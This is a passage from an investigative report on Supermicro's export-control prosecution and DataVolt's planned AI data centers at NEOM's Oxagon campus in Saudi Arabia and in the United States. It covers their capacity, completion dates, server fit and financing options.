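Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods. The plea agreement requires Sun to testify if prosecutors ask, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). That testimony could reveal more about who at Supermicro knew what. The court is due to sentence Sun in September 2027. As of December 2026, it has not tested the case against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Prosecutors say Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large.

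Supermicro's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed on June 9, updated the risk factors in its earlier reports. The company has disclosed subpoenas and the risk of a denial order. BIS can use such an order to bar a company from taking part in exports of American goods and technology, even without a criminal conviction.

A denial order would stop Supermicro from supplying DataVolt in Saudi Arabia, regardless of their agreement. Even without one, BIS might examine Supermicro's license applications more closely or attach stricter conditions. DataVolt could turn to Dell or Hewlett Packard Enterprise instead, but either company would need a license for the same kind of servers.

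## The Saudi and US sites the servers were meant for

DataVolt has started building at one site, its Oxagon campus, that could eventually take most of Supermicro's servers. The part under construction will have 100 MW, far too little for $20 billion of equipment. According to DataVolt's original release, some of the servers would go to the United States, but the company does not appear to have named a site there.

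### Oxagon from agreement to groundbreaking

Oxagon is part of NEOM, a region that Saudi Arabia is developing in its northwest. In February 2025, three months before the Supermicro deal, NEOM and DataVolt signed an agreement for a 1.5 GW data center campus at Oxagon. NEOM (2025) announced that Oxagon would lease DataVolt the land and help with infrastructure, and that DataVolt would invest an initial $5 billion in a first phase that would operate by 2028.

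In September 2025 DataVolt agreed a memorandum with LG Electronics for cooling equipment, according to the *DataVolt/ NEOM* entry in MEED Projects' database of construction projects. Supermicro's memorandum also covers liquid cooling, so the two could overlap unless LG cools the buildings and Supermicro cools the racks. In November Humain and DataVolt announced a partnership to develop several gigawatts of data centers. Zawya's report on the partnership did not list the sites.

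Construction started later than planned. On January 12, 2026, DataVolt was evaluating bids for the main contract from Sterling & Wilson, Larsen & Toubro and others. MEED Projects expected an award within a month, though its entry also gives June 2026 as the award date. Humain and DataVolt announced the groundbreaking on August 31 in NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026) but did not name a contractor.

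### A campus for selling computing abroad

Nanda wants to use cheap Saudi electricity to run computing services for customers in other countries. He expects the kingdom to become one of the largest exporters of computing power within eight to ten years, as it already is of oil, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia bets on exporting computing, AI to the world* (2026). A customer in Europe would send data through a subsea cable, and the servers at Oxagon would process it and send the results back the same way. The distance adds a short delay, which hardly matters for training a model, since that can take weeks, but matters more for a service that has to answer users immediately.

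The electricity would come from NEOM's own renewable grid. The database entry lists large batteries and gas turbines as backup, which together could run the site for up to about 48 hours without the grid. The turbines can burn green hydrogen, made by splitting water with renewable power. Nanda also told Mukaddam and colleagues that DataVolt would use seawater for cooling. Seawater cooling reduces the need for fresh water, and the liquid from the racks normally passes its heat to the seawater through a metal barrier that keeps the two separate.

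The environmental promises have become weaker. In February 2025 NEOM said it aimed for a campus that ran entirely on renewable power, with net-zero emissions. In August 2026 it said it expected the first facility to "integrate renewable energy sources" and did not mention net zero. Nanda had still described net zero as the aim in his interview, apparently early that year.

It is also unclear whether DataVolt will sell all the computing capacity abroad. Nanda told Martin it would, but Middle East AI News (2026) expected the first 100 MW to serve both domestic and global companies. Humain develops its own Arabic language model and could use some of the capacity itself. Nanda was probably describing his sales plan rather than a restriction on who may buy.

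DataVolt has another Saudi site that suits domestic customers better. It plans an AI data center on a 55,000-square-meter plot in a technology park in east Riyadh, where it expects demand from cloud providers and businesses in the kingdom (Tech Observer, 2025). DataVolt worked on the project with MODON, the state authority for industrial cities (TechAfrica News, 2025). Some of Supermicro's servers could go there, but neither company has said they will.

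### The shrinking first phase and the completion date

Some reports make the campus sound much closer to completion than it is, because sources have used "first phase" to mean different things. NEOM did not give the size of the first phase in its February 2025 release. Howard Wu, Oxagon's executive director, put it at 300 MW in Arab News' *Oxagon to host one of the world’s largest AI data centers* (2025). A day later, MEED's *Neom and DataVolt announce $5bn data centre project* (2025) applied the term to the whole 1.5 GW. That was probably a misreading, since NEOM had said DataVolt would build the 1.5 GW in phases.

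By August 2026 the first phase had become 360 MW, with 100 MW under construction. Middle East AI News suggested that the project with Humain had replaced the original $5 billion agreement. But NEOM still described the 360 MW as the start of a 1.5 GW campus, so the project looks more like the same plan with a new partner and a smaller first phase.

The completion date is also disputed. In September 2026, Nanda told Martin that DataVolt would finish the 100 MW facility within 13 months, which he called the fastest time in the world for a facility of that kind. The facility would then be finished by early October 2027. A week earlier, NEOM had expected the capacity to be available in 2028.

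A customer agreement in October 2026 gave some support to Nanda's date. Nebius, which rents out AI computing over the internet, signed a preliminary framework to take up to 50 MW, half of the first 100 MW, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. The capacity for Nebius would arrive in stages from the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

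| Date of account | Source | What would be ready | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | NEOM | First phase, size not given | By 2028 |
| February 2025 | Wu, in Arab News | 300 MW | By 2028 |
| February 2025 | MEED | 1.5 GW | By 2028 |
| January 2026 | MEED Projects | 1.5 GW | December 2028 |
| August 2026 | NEOM | 100 MW | 2028 |
| September 2026 | Nanda, in Martin | 100 MW | About October 2027 |
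| November 2026 | Nexithon Technologies | First part of Nebius's 50 MW | From the fourth quarter of 2027 |

The recent dates could all be right if DataVolt opens the first computer rooms in late 2027 and the rest in 2028. In that case the schedule would not have slipped since September 2026, but Nanda's 13 months would cover only part of the facility.

DataVolt's record in Tashkent gives reason to doubt the faster schedule. It began building a 12 MW data center there in May 2024 and expected to open it in late 2026, about two and a half years later. At Oxagon, it would have to build eight times the capacity in less than half the time. A larger site doesn't take proportionally longer, because crews can work on several parts at once, but 2028 still seems the safer date for the full 100 MW.

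### How many of the servers would fit

By the earlier estimate, $20 billion of equipment would need between 625 and about 1,670 MW. The first 100 MW at Oxagon could therefore hold 6 to 16 percent of it, and the 360 MW phase 22 to 58 percent. The complete campus could hold all of it at the low end of the estimate and about nine-tenths at the high end. Slightly less might fit in practice, because the estimate covers only the racks, while Wu called his 300 MW a "site-wide" figure, which suggests that it included power for cooling.

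The design might also need to change. The January 2026 database entry lists the campus's power density as 50 kW per rack, well below the 125 to 250 kW assumed for one of Supermicro's GB300 racks. If 50 kW were the limit for every rack, the campus could not run the kind of system the estimate is based on. But the figure may be an average that includes storage and networking racks, or DataVolt may have revised it since.

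Martin reported that the 100 MW facility would cost around $1 billion but didn't say whether that included servers. It almost certainly doesn't include a full set, because at the $3 million a rack used earlier, filling 100 MW with GB300 racks would cost between $1.2 billion and $2.4 billion, excluding the building. Nexithon Technologies reported that in November 2026 Humain arranged a loan of up to $293 million for GPUs and their installation in about 25 MW of capacity. At that rate, buying and installing GPUs for 100 MW would cost about $1.2 billion, which is also more than Martin's figure for the facility.

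The $1 billion fits the cost of a building with its power and cooling systems. That is $10 million per megawatt, the same rate as MEED Projects' $15 billion figure for the 1.5 GW campus, though its entry also lists a net value of $10 billion. The original plan, at $5 billion for 300 MW, would have cost nearly $17 million per megawatt. Wu said that plan ran from the energy grid to the AI servers and their software, so the $5 billion may have included some computing equipment.

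DataVolt might not buy all the servers itself. ServerNews' *Nebius арендует до 50 МВт в дата-центре в городе будущего Неом* (2026) describes the Nebius agreement as a lease of data center capacity. Companies like Nebius often lease space and power and install their own servers. If Nebius does that at Oxagon, it would choose the supplier for up to half of the first 100 MW, leaving DataVolt room for only 3 to 8 percent of what the memorandum covers.

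None of the accounts of these projects names Supermicro as the supplier at a particular site. NEOM's August announcement and Martin's article do not mention Supermicro at all. Nanda listed it with LG and Humain as a technology partner in his interview with Mukaddam and colleagues, so he apparently still counted on the relationship in early 2026, but he did not connect the company to Oxagon, Riyadh or Tashkent.

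### The missing American sites

Far less is publicly known about the plan to invest $20 billion in the United States than about Oxagon. By early December 2026, no site, land purchase, power contract, permit or partner had become public.

Other foreign investors had been more specific than DataVolt, which has not named a state for its American data centers. In January 2025, Trump announced that Damac, a property company in the United Arab Emirates, would also spend $20 billion on American data centers, and named eight states, Bisnow reported.

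Developers often keep a site secret while they negotiate for land, and may buy it through a company with an unfamiliar name, so DataVolt could have made progress that nobody has connected to it. However, it has had good reason to publicize any progress on a pledge the president announced, and its descriptions of its business have shifted away from the United States. Mukaddam and colleagues listed projects in Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan, and in August 2026 NEOM described DataVolt's plans as covering "Saudi Arabia and Central Asia". DataVolt has an office in California, but NEOM already listed a US office in February 2025, before the pledge.

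An American campus would have one advantage for the Supermicro deal, because servers installed there need no export license. But DataVolt would still have to find a large supply of electricity, which is scarce in the United States, and it would lose the cheap Saudi power that Nanda has based the business on.

### How DataVolt could pay

Nanda told Martin in September 2026 that DataVolt was close to securing finance for the first facility at Oxagon. No closing appears to have been announced since.

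Nanda knows the power plant business from ACWA Power. Developers in that business commonly use project finance, in which a separate company owns the plant and lenders rely on that company's income rather than on the developer's other assets. To get a loan, the company usually needs a customer that has agreed to buy the plant's output for many years. The developer and its partners put in the rest of the money and take the first losses if the project fails.

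Lenders can finance a data center building in much the same way if a reliable tenant signs a long lease. GPUs are harder to finance because they lose value quickly when a new generation appears, so lenders want their money back sooner. DataVolt would probably need either separate loans for the buildings and the servers or tenants that bring their own servers. At $10 million per megawatt, buildings for all of the Supermicro equipment would cost another $6 billion to $17 billion, bringing the whole program to roughly $26 billion to $37 billion.

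Nebius could help DataVolt borrow, but a preliminary agreement alone would not be enough. Lenders would want a binding lease that set the rent and the length of the lease, and would look closely at whether Nebius could pay. The headline of Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) presents the deal as done.

One possible lender is Infra, Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund, which made the GPU loan to Humain. According to Nexithon Technologies, Infra wants customers to have signed, or be in advanced negotiations, for at least half of a project's capacity before it completes a loan. Nebius's 50 MW would be half of the first 100 MW, though that may be a coincidence. There is no public sign that DataVolt has applied for a loan from Infra.

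Humain could also pay part of the cost, but the partners have not disclosed how they will divide ownership or spending. The state oil company Aramco bought 49 percent of Humain in November 2026 and was contributing about $2.6 billion in cash that year. Infra also agreed to lend Humain up to $373 million for substations and power lines that could serve 1 GW. However, Nexithon Technologies does not tie either loan to Oxagon, and Humain has many other projects to fund. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Humain was turning to outside investors as the Saudi government reined in spending.

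Humain may be more useful for finding customers. It plans a $10 billion venture fund that will invest only in companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centers or employ people in the kingdom. Some of those companies could become tenants at Oxagon.

So far, DataVolt has financed its Tashkent data center. CairoScene reported that the $150 million came from four development lenders: the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, the OPEC Fund, Germany's DEG and France's Proparco. Such lenders exist partly to support projects that commercial banks consider too risky. Their backing suggests that DataVolt can satisfy demanding lenders, but not that commercial banks would lend it billions.

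DataVolt announced the Tashkent financing two years after it started construction, so breaking ground at Oxagon does not prove it has the money to finish. It also went ahead in Tashkent without a publicly confirmed tenant. The telecom company Beeline Uzbekistan may become the main customer, but its memorandum with DataVolt is not binding, as ServerNews' *Саудовская DataVolt строит в Узбекистане 12-МВт дата-центр стоимостью $150 млн* (2026) noted. Uzbek officials expect a foreign partner to invest $5 billion by 2030 in two more data centers of 250 MW each, which could compete with Oxagon for DataVolt's money.

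The first Oxagon facility will cost nearly seven times as much as the Tashkent one, and $20 billion of servers would cost more than 130 times as much. Even if lenders covered 70 percent of the servers' cost, DataVolt and its partners would have to provide $6 billion themselves.
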